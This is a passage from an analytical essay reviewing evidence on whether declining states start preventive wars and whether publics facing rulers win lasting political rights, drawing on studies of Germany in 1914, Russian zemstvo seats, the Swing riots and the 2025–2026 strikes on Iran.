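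In his later article, Levy accepts that preventive reasoning contributed to many wars, but he cannot think of one in which it would have been enough by itself. When Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, its leaders feared the weapons Egypt was buying from Czechoslovakia, but they also believed another war was coming and had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Levy therefore prefers to talk about preventive motives rather than preventive wars.

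Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* reaches a very different result from Taylor's. He listed 94 wars between 1648 and 2008 that caused at least 1,000 deaths and involved at least one great or rising power, and used historians' accounts to decide who started each war and why. He recorded 107 motives because some wars had more than one.

| Motive | Times recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank among states) | 62 | 58% |
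| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Lebow's security category includes preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars to preserve a regime, so preventive wars as he codes them must account for less than a fifth of the total.

Lebow set out to show that standing is the main cause of war, and he did the coding himself. He tried to offset any bias by favouring other motives in doubtful cases. For 1914, for example, he gave security equal weight although he thinks standing mattered more. But standing and prevention are hard to separate. If a government goes to war because it fears losing its place among the great powers, Lebow could record the motive as standing. Levy would call it preventive only if the government was responding to a loss of military power, while the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, whom Levy cites, uses a definition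 of prevention that can include a loss of prestige. Such differences in definition may explain much of the gap between Taylor's "every war" and Lebow's 18 percent.

Lebow's data also give a rough idea of how often declining powers start wars. He classified states as dominant, great, rising or declining, and added up the years states spent in each category. Declining powers made at most 18 decisions to start a war over a total of 498 years, or about one every 28 years. Ordinary great powers started one about every 26 years and dominant powers one about every 10. Lebow's totals vary within the article, so small differences between these rates are unreliable, but declining powers do not seem unusually aggressive.

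Most of the declining great powers in Lebow's count had already fallen a long way. He counts Spain as declining from 1713 to 1900 and the Ottoman Empire from 1683 to 1918, and argues that such states fight mainly for revenge and nearly always lose. In Fearon's model, the declining party is still strong but about to weaken. Levy expects the preventive motive to be strongest in states like that, since a state needs a reasonable chance of winning now as well as something to fear later. He thinks this is why weak states rarely attack stronger rivals that are still growing, with Japan in 1941 as an important exception. In strength, most publics are probably closer to the declining Ottoman Empire than to a great power at its peak.

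### Starting from declines

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, started from declines instead. They found eighteen cases since 1870 of "acute relative decline", which they defined as a great power losing a place in the ranking of shares of world economic output and not regaining it for at least five years. A state that fell from third to fourth place and stayed there for six years would count, whether or not any state attacked another.

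*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same two political scientists, gives the main results. Between 11 and 15 of the 18 states retrenched, meaning they cut back their commitments to match their reduced means. War broke out close to the change in rank in one to four cases, or 6 to 22 percent.

Over five years, the armed forces of declining great powers shrank by 0.8 percent on average, while those of other great powers grew by 2.1 percent. Declining powers raised military spending by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the others. Cuts were generally larger where decline was steeper. Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and their disputes were less likely to escalate. Those in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, about twice the usual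 number.

These declining great powers saved money, looked for allies and gave up risky commitments, and very few gambled on war. If decline usually made states aggressive, we would expect the opposite.

MacDonald and Parent also argue that retrenchment works. Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their rank, compared with none of the three that did not retrench. This difference could be due to chance. If every state had a 40 percent chance of recovering whether or not it retrenched, all three would still fail to recover about 22 percent of the time. States with good prospects may also have found it easier to retrench.

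The low number of wars is more solid, but it doesn't count strongly against the bargaining models, because a change in economic rank can come with a very small change in power. Suppose two states have equal economies, one grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. The faster-growing state overtakes its rival at once, but its chance of winning rises only from 50 to 52.4 percent in ten years. In the worked example based on Powell's model, the declining side would tolerate a rise of about 3 percentage points in a single year, even when its rival made all the offers, so the models predict peace between two states like these.

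The shifts that should cause war are much larger and faster, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe economic shifts of that kind as exceedingly rare. Most of the eighteen cases may therefore provide little evidence of how a state responds to a sudden collapse in its power.

### Declines that the count leaves out

The historian Philip Zelikow also objects to the measure because of the cases it leaves out. In *Decline or Renewal?*, Zelikow (2019) reviews the book that MacDonald and Parent developed from their article. The book has sixteen cases instead of the article's eighteen, and none is American or Chinese. It therefore omits China's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when tens of millions of people starved, and the United States of the 1970s. It also omits Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing power.

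Zelikow argues that states respond to what their leaders believe about decline, so researchers should look in each great power's history for periods of serious debate about whether the country was falling behind and what to do about it. This method would count the United States from 1949 to 1954, when it considered preventive war. MacDonald and Parent reply that output is an objective measure and that no alternative works as well across countries and periods. Counting debates also has its own bias, because a government considering war is likely to leave more records of its fears than one that quietly trims its budget.

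China responded differently to decline in the two cases Zelikow describes. During the Great Leap Forward, it broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution had weakened it further, it retrenched and made peace with the United States. Zelikow still agrees with MacDonald and Parent's main conclusion, and thinks it would hold even if his method tripled the number of cases.

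The count also gives every case the same weight. The sixteen cases include both leading and middling powers, as a Defense One review of the book (2018) notes. A state that drops from first to second place may lose far more influence than one that drops from fifth to sixth, and may have more reason to resist.

Timing causes a further difficulty, because MacDonald and Parent's cases begin with a loss of rank. Preventive action makes most sense before that loss, and if it works, the loss may never happen. Suppose twenty states each expect a rival to overtake them. Four attack, and two of these succeed in keeping their place. A researcher who counts only states that fell in rank will find eighteen declines and two wars, a rate of 11 percent. The true rate among states that expected to decline was 20 percent. Nobody knows how many real cases are missing for this reason. Lebow found that nearly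 all the states that started very large wars lost them, which suggests that few of the missing cases are wars of that size.

### The problem of the denominator

Taylor's claim and MacDonald and Parent's claim could both be true. Taylor's is about the share of *wars* that had a preventive motive, while theirs is about the share of *declines* that led to war. These shares can be very different because declines are much more common than wars.

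Neither of them shows whether fear of decline makes war more likely. For that, researchers also need to know how often states fight when nobody expects to decline. Here is an invented example with 300 pairs of rival states:

| | Pairs | Pairs that went to war | Share that went to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side expects to decline | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Neither side expects to decline | 100 | 4 | 4% |

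Two-thirds of the twelve wars had a preventive motive, but 96 percent of the 200 declines ended peacefully. Expecting to decline makes no difference to the risk of war, since pairs in which no decline was expected fought just as often.

Suppose that only one of the 100 pairs in the second row had gone to war. Fear of decline would then quadruple the risk of war, from 1 to 4 percent, although 96 percent of declines would still end peacefully. Decline can therefore greatly increase the risk of war even if few declining states fight.

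The statistical studies disagree about which of these situations is closer to the truth. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) devised a measure of the preventive motive to check how often the motive was present when wars broke out and to estimate its effect on the chance of war. He found that it was often present but had no consistent effect, much as in the table.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, found that when one state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. They argue that leaders respond to the power they expect a rival to have, so measuring present power is not enough. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts to estimate its future chance of winning a war.

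Bell and Johnson's test is closer to Fearon's model, in which the declining side acts on what it expects to happen. But the test uses researchers' forecasts in place of leaders' beliefs, and leaders may have been much more frightened or complacent than the data justified.

Levy argues that the standard data on armies, industry and population, which researchers use to measure national power, do not capture sudden shifts well. Some of the shifts that frightened governments most were sudden, such as Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, Egypt's purchase of Czech weapons or Iraq's nuclear programme. This criticism probably applies to both studies, and measures that miss the largest shifts would tend to make the effect of decline look smaller than it is. Levy also recommends separate measures of military, economic and demographic power instead of a single index, and names Lemke's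 study as one that would benefit.

### Whether democracies start preventive wars

Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. According to Schweller, declining authoritarian leaders have preferred to fight, while declining democracies have made concessions to the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. Their choice among these depended on whether the rising state was also a democracy.

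If this is right, voters may be one reason declining states wait. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought Americans would support bold military action only out of "great anger or great fright", and that a rival's growing strength would not frighten them enough. Levy adds that American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time.

Schweller's claim covers only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes limited strikes such as Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981. He also excludes imperial wars, and he expects public opinion to discourage preventive war against strong opponents but not against weak ones.

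Levy calls Schweller's claim too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are less likely to fight preventive wars. Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 are possible exceptions. Political Violence at a Glance describes the Iraq invasion as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. The invasion may not contradict Schweller's claim if the claim covers only opponents of similar strength, since Iraq was far weaker than the United States.

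But a narrower claim covers fewer declines, and a record of no attacks is convincing only if democracies had many occasions to attack. If democracies attacked in a quarter of such declines, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no attack in ten declines, and a 24 percent chance of seeing none in five.

Authoritarian states often wait too. Schweller gives the example of France, which stayed out of the 1866 war between Prussia and Austria over the leadership of Germany, although the winner was likely to become a stronger neighbour. MacDonald and Parent found that democracies and other states were about equally likely to retrench. The type of government may therefore have more effect on whether a state ever considers a preventive war than on how it usually handles decline.

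### What a peaceful decline may conceal

A peaceful decline looks like inaction by the declining side, but it can also happen because the rising side held back or the two sides made a deal.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state does not arm if it expects that doing so will provoke an attack. Suppose 100 governments could build a weapon that would threaten a stronger neighbour. Ninety decide against it because they expect the neighbour to attack. Ten go ahead, and the neighbour attacks three of them. A count of wars would include the three attacks, and a count of power shifts would include the seven that the neighbour tolerated. Neither would include the ninety governments that held back, although they are the best evidence that the neighbour was willing to act.

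To find such cases, researchers would have to study states that might have risen but did not. Levy notes that most case histories focus on the state considering an attack and neglect its rival. Few examine whether the rival feared an attack, tried to calm its opponent or tried to gain time.

Established powers can instead bargain with a rising state. Lebow observes that great powers have generally preferred to turn a rising state's aggression towards other countries, and have then moderated it by accepting the state as a great power. This recognition usually followed a victory. Germany gained it after the Franco-Prussian War, the United States around the time it defeated Spain, and Japan after it defeated Russia. These deals did not prevent every war, but they let most of the established powers come to terms with the newcomer without fighting it.

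A declining state that retrenches from a distant region might do so in return for a treaty that protects its interests closer to home, or it might simply leave. MacDonald and Parent's retrenchment totals do not separate these outcomes. Similarly, a state that loses its territory one slice at a time, as in Fearon's model, has the same record of peace as one that exchanged some territory for a lasting guarantee.

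The counts show that declining states seldom fight, but not how often they used their remaining strength to secure lasting terms. This is the most important gap in the evidence on declining publics. A better dataset would record what each declining state asked for while it was still strong, what it received, and how much of that it still had twenty years later.

### The strikes on Iran

Governments still occasionally use preventive force. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. A nuclear weapon would have made Iran much stronger in a single step, which is the most dangerous kind of shift in the models. This shift would not count under MacDonald and Parent's method, because no great power was losing its economic rank.

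Senior Israeli politicians called Israel's attack on Iran "preemptive", but DW reported that legal analysts were more likely to call it preventive. The distinction matters because force is much easier to justify under international law against an imminent attack than against a distant threat. Karnavas, in *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, says Israeli intelligence reportedly believed Iran was only months away from being able to build a weapon, which he describes as urgent but not immediate. He adds that, in Israel's view, diplomacy had failed and the opportunity to act might soon disappear.

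Most of the legal commentary on the June strikes was critical. An article published by West Point's Lieber Institute argues that they were not lawful self-defence, although it considers other possible justifications for using force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A petition by international law scholars, published by Völkerrechtsblog, rejects "preventive self-defense" altogether. Commentary in Just Security argues only that if Israel was acting against a threat that was not imminent, there is good reason to consider the attack unlawful, even given the growing evidence that Iran was violating its treaty obligations. It points out that the UN Security Council took this approach to Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq.

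Political scientists use "preventive" to describe the motive for an attack, not its legality. The June strikes fit this usage well, because their defenders argued that Iran would be more dangerous later. Political Violence at a Glance had already written in 2013 that an American war to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons would be preventive. But a government that calls its attack preventive weakens its legal case, so official statements are a poor guide to how many attacks are preventive.

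The strikes are also a problem for Schweller's claim, because Israel and the United States both hold competitive elections. The claim might still hold if the June fighting fell below his threshold for a war, or if Iran counts as a weak opponent.

A longer war followed, beginning with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Goes on Offensive as Diplomacy with US Stalls* (2026). The preventive motive is less clear here. According to Briefly's summary of Guardian reporting, Israel's president cited Iran's nuclear programme as the justification, but President Trump had previously claimed to have destroyed Iran's nuclear capability. If that claim was true, a much smaller shift remained to be prevented, although Iran might have been able to rebuild.

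Levy writes that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's point that most wars leave the underlying problem unsolved also seems relevant. In early November 2026, Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with no breakthrough* (2026) described a war that had lasted eight months, with the two governments still exchanging messages through mediators. In August, Iran International's *Iran security chief hints at nuclear doctrine shift after US attacks* (2026) had reported that Iran's top security official was suggesting the country might reconsider its rejection of nuclear weapons, arguing that the American attacks had strengthened the case for a bomb as a deterrent. He may have said this to gain leverage in the talks, and Iran might have decided to build a bomb even if nobody had attacked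 it.

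## Statistical studies of unrest and political rights

Nineteenth- and early twentieth-century Europe offers better evidence than counts of wars on whether a public can turn brief leverage into lasting rights. Rulers there often extended political rights while they faced riots at home or revolutions in neighboring countries. A link between unrest and reform doesn't by itself confirm Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, since frightened rulers may also use force or pay people off. The model's more unusual prediction is that people who can seldom threaten their rulers should win more rights than people who can do so often.

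### Seats for Russian peasants

In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs, peasants legally bound to private estates. Three years later he created local assemblies, called zemstva, which could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. Landowners, urban property owners and peasant communities each elected their own members, and the law fixed each group's number of seats in every district. Peasants got about 40 percent of the seats overall. Their share ranged from 15 to 69 percent by district, and they had a majority in only eight of 365 districts.

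In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) studied why some districts gave peasants more seats than others. For each district, they calculated the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a Soviet-era chronicle lists a peasant disturbance. The average was about 30 percent, or four years out of thirteen. In one of the larger events, more than 17,000 peasants in Perm province demonstrated against the terms of emancipation, and soldiers shot some of them.

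All the districts received their assemblies at the same time, soon after emancipation had set off new unrest. The researchers could therefore compare peasants who rebelled often with peasants who rebelled rarely, when the government had reason to worry about both.

Peasants got fewer seats in districts with more unrest, as the model predicts. In a simple comparison the difference is small: peasants' share of seats was only about one percentage point lower in a district at the 75th percentile of unrest than in one at the 25th. But the chronicle misses many disturbances and includes some that probably didn't frighten anyone, and such errors can make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

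To get around this problem, Castañeda Dower and colleagues used an *instrument*, something that affects unrest and, they assume, affects seats only through unrest. Their main instrument was serfs' share of the population in 1858. Serfs rebelled more than other peasants, and where they lived depended largely on land that Russia's rulers had given to nobles decades or centuries earlier. When the researchers use only the differences in unrest that serfdom predicts, the peasants' share falls from 48.3 percent in the quieter district to 38.5 percent in the one with more unrest.

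Serfdom could have affected seats in other ways. The rules tied seats partly to property, and districts with many serfs presumably had more noble estates. Officials may also have thought former serfs unfit to govern. Controlling for the number of rural schools or for the land that the emancipation law assigned to peasants hardly changes the estimate.

The researchers also tried religious polarization as an instrument, which is highest where two faiths of equal size live side by side. The government relied on religious leaders to keep order, and this worked less well in mixed districts. The estimate is about three-quarters as large as the one based on serfdom, and much less precise. Since the two instruments are almost unrelated, a single flaw is unlikely to explain both results. But officials might have distrusted peasants who were not Orthodox Christians, and once the researchers allow for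 that, the estimate becomes too uncertain to be of much use.

Officials gave landowning nobles in Solikamskii, one of the most turbulent districts, more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In two peaceful districts of Kazan province with about as many eligible nobles as Solikamskii, they let peasants dominate.

### Where the schools went

The pattern of seats matches the model's prediction, but it may have a different cause. In the model, rulers can give restive peasants fewer seats because the constant threat of revolt makes promises of future payments believable. If this explanation is right, restive peasants should have received more payments, especially in districts with no assembly, where payments were the only way to keep the peace. The link between unrest and payments should be weaker in districts with an assembly, because restive peasants there had fewer seats with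 which to demand spending.

Castañeda Dower and colleagues tested this with the number of rural schools that opened between 1860 and 1880 in 488 districts with and without assemblies, and found the opposite. Among districts without an assembly, those where the share of years with unrest was 10 percentage points higher opened about 0.09 fewer schools per 1,000 rural people, a third of the average increase. The difference among districts with an assembly was only about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

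Schools are only one kind of payment, but the pattern is the same in an estimate that allows for other spending, such as health care. Most of the districts without assemblies were also in outlying regions, including western borderlands where Polish nobles were powerful, and the government may have had other reasons to spend less on restive peasants there.

The result on schools casts doubt on what the result on seats suggests by itself, that rulers offer lasting rights to people who cannot threaten them often. That would be good news for a public about to lose its leverage, but officials may have given more seats to peaceful peasants because they did not fear them.

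Castañeda Dower and colleagues think officials probably worried that seats would help rebellious peasants organise, a danger similar to the one Paine describes in power sharing. The central government, which paid for the troops, may instead have given local nobles more seats in restive districts so that they would keep order themselves. The researchers find simple punishment a less convincing explanation, partly because a government that wanted to look tough had little reason to create the assemblies at all.

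Under any of these explanations, peaceful peasants got their seats because they seemed harmless, not because they used their leverage well. Rulers might offer rights to a weakening public for the same reason, but rulers who grant rights because they feel safe are not committed to keeping them in place.

Peasants still seem to have benefited from their seats. Steven Nafziger had found earlier that assemblies with more peasant members spent more on public services and taxed nobles more heavily. Peasants were usually in the minority, but more seats made it easier for them to form a majority with progressive nobles.

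### Revolutions abroad

Riots are an imperfect measure of how threatened rulers feel, because whatever causes the riots may also cause reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries instead. In March 1848 the king of Denmark could follow revolution spreading across central Europe day by day, and he promised reform, including a wider franchise, to a crowd outside his palace before anything similar happened in Copenhagen.

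Their main sample covers 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938. They recorded what share of adult men could vote each year and counted revolutions elsewhere in Europe. Some versions give more weight to revolutions in countries nearby or with a related language. They found that one more revolution abroad went with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. Because changes in the franchise tend to last, the estimated effect builds up to about 30 points in the long run.

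In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, one more revolution abroad raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75 percent. If the chance of reform would otherwise have been 5 percent, it would rise to about 8 percent, so most revolutions still did not lead to reform in any given neighbour.

A revolution in Paris was news everywhere in Europe, and in any one year the count of revolutions abroad is nearly the same for every country. The main difficulty is therefore separating the effect of these revolutions from that of a continental slump or a new political idea. Aidt and Jensen do this by using each country's distance from the revolutions. Countries closer to a revolution responded more strongly, which fits the idea that their rulers felt more threatened. This result holds when they control for everything that affected all the countries in the same year, although some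 of the estimates become less certain. Accounting for the number of liberal writers living in each country made little difference.

Other explanations are still possible, since neighbouring countries share more than a fear of revolution. But Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the whole result. The timing also mostly fits their explanation, since the revolutions of 1820, 1830 and 1848 came before the reforms everywhere except Switzerland, though the order of events around the First World War is less clear. The effect is smaller in a larger sample of up to 21 countries, which includes much of eastern and southern Europe. Aidt and Jensen could not measure repression, but they suspect that rulers in those regions chose it more often.

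Evidence from outside Europe is similar. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought might also weaken a government directly, for example by reducing its revenue, in which case the estimate would overstate the effect of riots.

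These studies suggest that alarmed rulers are more likely to share power. They do not show that rulers do so *because* the threat is temporary, since a lasting threat would alarm them too. Only the Russian study compares groups by how often they posed a threat.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began riots that spread across much of southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks, demanded money and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing their work. The riots are named after "Captain Swing", the invented signature on many of the threatening letters sent to farmers and landowners.

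The riots fell between two general elections. In the summer of 1830, the Whigs, who favoured limited parliamentary reform, won 43 percent of English seats. In March 1831 their reform bill got through a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. A new election that spring was in effect a referendum on the bill, and the Whigs won 56 percent. (Both figures include a handful of Radicals, who wanted to go further.)

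Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, an average of between nine and ten. Among constituencies with similar political histories, economies and voting rules, those with more riots nearby swung further towards the Whigs. On the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the Whigs' gain. As a check, Aidt and Franck also tried to "predict" the 1830 result from the riots, nearly all of which came later, and could not.

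Aidt and Franck also used an instrument, the travel time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began. The resulting estimates are two to five times as large, enough to explain the entire Whig gain. On that basis, Aidt and colleagues conclude that the reformers would not have won their majority without the riots.

In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) rejects that conclusion. He argues that the larger estimates arise because Aidt and Franck assumed that every riot had the same effect everywhere. In the paper's online appendix, the effect is concentrated in dairy-farming areas and in seats where no incumbent was standing.

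Saiegh calculates that the riots gave reformers between 23 and 30 seats. The Whigs gained about 65 English seats in all, so this is not far from Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate. The disagreement is mainly about whether reform depended on those seats. Each seat that changes sides moves the government's margin by two votes, so 30 seats are worth 60. The government won its votes on reform by an average of 96.5, and it would usually have won without those seats.

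With a wider radius of 50 kilometres, the riots could have changed the result in 46 seats, worth 92 votes. That is nearly all of the average margin, so Saiegh's case is weaker if the riots also worried voters who lived further away. Some votes were also much closer than the average, although most of those that might have gone the other way at the committee stage concerned details, such as how the bill classified particular boroughs.

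The instrument has another problem. Aidt and Franck chose travel time because the riots seemed to have spread along the roads. But *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell, 2021) found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade networks, not transport networks. Distance from Sevenoaks may still predict where riots happened. But if people who traded with each other also shared political opinions, places with close ties to Kent might have moved towards the Whigs even without riots.

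Whether or not the riots helped the Reform Act of 1832 pass, it did not give the rioters the vote. The Act extended the franchise to people with a certain amount of property and raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, but farm labourers remained excluded. According to the *Online Appendix to “The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform”* (2022), courts tried more than 800 rioters, executed four, and sent most of the others they convicted to prison or to penal colonies overseas.

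The same appendix also covers the police forces that reformed town councils had to set up after 1835. Police spending per person rose by about 77 percent more in towns that had been near an average number of rioters than in towns with none nearby. People with temporary leverage may therefore frighten their rulers into a concession that goes to somebody else, and the recipients may then help pay to control the people who frightened the rulers.

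### Rival explanations of suffrage

Rulers might extend the vote for reasons that have little to do with revolt. The main explanations imply different timing for reform and different beneficiaries.

| Explanation | When reform should come | Who should gain the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | When rulers learn that a revolt might succeed | People who could revolt, or lead one |
| Elite competition | When one faction expects new voters to help it win | That faction's likely supporters |
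| Demand for public goods | When services such as sanitation become more valuable | People who would vote for services over favours to a few |
| Wartime mobilization | During large wars or soon after them | People whom the state needs to fight |
| Confident rulers | When unrest is low or rulers can control it | People the rulers trust |

The Reform Act partly fits an explanation based on elite competition. The Whigs had wanted to give property owners the vote long before the riots, in part because they expected these voters to support them. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a study of the one-vote victory in March 1831, finds that political expedience, peaceful agitation and mass support for reform all influenced members of parliament.

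Fear of revolution could still explain why the new voters were middle-class rather than poor. A revolution needs leaders as well as crowds, and in the early nineteenth century the likely leaders were radicals and middle-class liberals. A government could hope to prevent a revolution by winning over the middle class, even if it gave the poor nothing. To tell the two explanations apart, historians would need private letters or minutes showing what ministers expected to happen if they refused reform.

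Elite competition might also explain the effect of revolutions abroad, if those revolutions strengthened the reformers' side of the argument. Aidt and Jensen reasoned that peaceful reforms abroad should then help reformers too. Reforms abroad had no detectable effect on the share of men who could vote, but they made reform more likely in a given year. The second result could also mean that rulers took a neighbour's reform as a sign of danger.

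Lizzeri and Persico argue that part of the elite can benefit from reform because a wider electorate pushes politicians to provide public services instead of favours for a few. If so, reform should follow the growth of cities, where people need services like sanitation more. Aidt and Jensen found no clear effect of urbanization, but the size of cities is a rough measure of what voters wanted. A better test would be whether spending moved from favours to services soon after each reform.

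The evidence for war as a cause is stronger. In Aidt and Jensen's data, being at war raised the share of men who could vote by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the short run, though it did not reliably predict the timing of major reforms. If governments extend the vote to get soldiers, the effect should be larger where they rely on mass conscription. In this explanation, people also have leverage, but it comes from their usefulness to the state rather than their ability to revolt. They would lose that leverage if the state no longer needed large numbers of people to fight.

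The argument that confident rulers grant reform is strongest where reform came in quiet times or went to people who had not protested, as with the Russian seats. The *Online Appendix to “The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform”* finds no reliable positive relationship between riots and the number of reform bills in Britain from 1750 to 1832. It presents the Reform Act as part of a Whig programme that first gave parliament more control over the Crown's spending and later created police forces. Members who had distrusted a royal police force were willing to fund the police once an elected body controlled the money. The economist Roger Congleton, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, adds that governments passed liberal reforms through existing constitutional procedures and that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

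All five explanations assume that rulers knew what they were doing. Treisman (2020) questions this in *Democracy by Mistake*, arguing that autocrats' errors can set off transitions to freer government. If many transitions happen this way, the public's strength will be a poor predictor of whether it gains rights.

### When the threat has gone

The franchise model assumes that rulers cannot take the vote back. For a public in permanent decline, the closest test would be to check whether rulers withdrew rights after the people who had won those rights were no longer a threat.

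Some European countries took rights back. Aidt and Jensen list France under the Second Empire, from 1852 to 1869, and Italy, Austria, Germany, Spain and Portugal between the world wars. They repeated their analysis of when reforms happened, excluding those that governments partly or wholly reversed within ten years. The effect of revolutions abroad became smaller but remained clear, so fear also produced concessions that lasted longer.

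However, ten years is a short time for a public whose power is fading slowly. The people who gained the vote in nineteenth-century Europe were also not in permanent decline. Aidt and Franck note that British reformers were far better organised by the 1860s than in 1830, and industrial workers across Europe went on to build unions and parties. Their votes may have lasted because their de facto power was growing. The interwar dictatorships are not a clean test either. In Italy and Germany, they followed years of strikes and street violence, so they look more like an attack on a threatening opponent than the quiet withdrawal of rights from a weak one.

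In Russia, the allocation of seats in the local assemblies did not change until 1890, when peasants received fewer. The government may have made this change because it had stopped fearing the peasants, but the study does not test that explanation, and the change came during a wider reaction under Alexander II's son against his father's reforms.

Losing representation can also make people less active in politics. In *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that places in England and Wales that gained representation in 1832 sent more petitions afterwards, partly because civil society there became better organised, while activism fell where representation shrank. A public that loses some of its rights may therefore become less able to defend the rest, even if its economic strength has not changed.

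These studies follow unrest up to the moment of reform, but none measures how a group's leverage changed afterwards and whether its rights survived. The Russian records might make this possible. If researchers could extend the count of disturbances from 1864 to 1890, they could check whether peasants lost more seats in the districts where unrest had died down.

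## Case histories of parties that saw their decline coming

A historian can follow one declining party for decades, from its first fears to whether any protection it won lasted. Four parties that expected to weaken behaved very differently. Germany went to war in 1914, while Britain and France let a defeated Germany rearm in the 1930s. White South Africans gave up their monopoly of power in return for guarantees. Hong Kong's residents tried to hold China to a promise they had no part in negotiating.

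### Germany in 1914

Germany had one of the strongest armies in Europe in 1914, but Russia had about two and a half times as many people and was using French loans to extend its railways towards the German border. Russia also planned to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917. In May 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told his Austrian counterpart, "To wait any longer meant a diminishing of our chances" (Ferguson 1994, *Public Finance and National Security*). He repeated the warning to Gottlieb von Jagow at the foreign ministry and, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, urged him to seize any opportunity for war if Germany wanted a chance of winning.

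Russia promised nothing about how it would use its new strength. On 31 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II gave the German emperor his word that Russian troops would do nothing provocative while talks about Serbia continued. That promise covered only the next few days and did not address Moltke's worry about the coming years. No court or third power could have enforced a longer promise. Russia could have limited its army or its railways, the kind of solution suggested by Chadefaux's model, but neither government seriously pursued this. When Russia proposed a five-year freeze on army sizes at the 1899 Hague peace conference, the German military delegate argued against it.

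The opportunity for war came on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. The next day Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, pressed the German chancellor to mobilise against Russia, although he accepted that this would probably bring France into the war. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

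There is good evidence that fear of decline influenced these decisions. In *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, Mombauer uses then newly discovered archival sources to argue that German leaders knowingly risked war to improve a worsening position, and that some officers wanted war for its own sake.

But German generals had been making this argument for almost forty years. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Moltke's uncle asked for a preventive war in 1875 and 1887, when he was chief of staff, and Alfred von Schlieffen asked for one in 1905. The political leaders refused each time, even in 1905, when Russia was losing a war against Japan and could hardly have fought another. In December 1912 Moltke told the emperor and his admirals that the sooner war came, the better. Müller (1912), an admiral who was there,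 wrote in his diary that the meeting had almost no results and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France.

Part of Moltke's complaint at that meeting was that Germany's opponents could arm faster because Germany's financial resources were limited. Germany enlarged its army considerably in 1912 and 1913, but chancellors held military spending down for domestic and financial reasons. Some of the decline that frightened the generals therefore resulted from German decisions about taxes and budgets, and Germany might have slowed it without a war.

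Historians have argued for a century about Germany's responsibility for the First World War. Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?* describes how Fritz Fischer claimed in the 1960s that Germany had planned the war in advance. Few historians fully accepted this, but by the 1980s most agreed that Germany was more responsible than the other great powers. Since then, Sean McMeekin has put most of the blame on Russia, which he thinks wanted Constantinople and the Straits, and Stefan Schmidt has argued that French leaders were willing to risk war for a diplomatic victory. Volker Berghahn still holds that Berlin and Vienna are the best places to look for the causes. Most of these historians now agree that the war was avoidable and that individual leaders chose it.

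Mombauer reports McMeekin's further point that conscription and the arms race were no less advanced during the Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13, which did not end in a general war. This counts against any explanation that relies only on slow changes in power. Mombauer thinks German leaders may have acted equally from fear and confidence, since they believed they still had an advantage. The declining party in Fearon's model should feel the same way, so evidence of confidence does not rule out a preventive motive.

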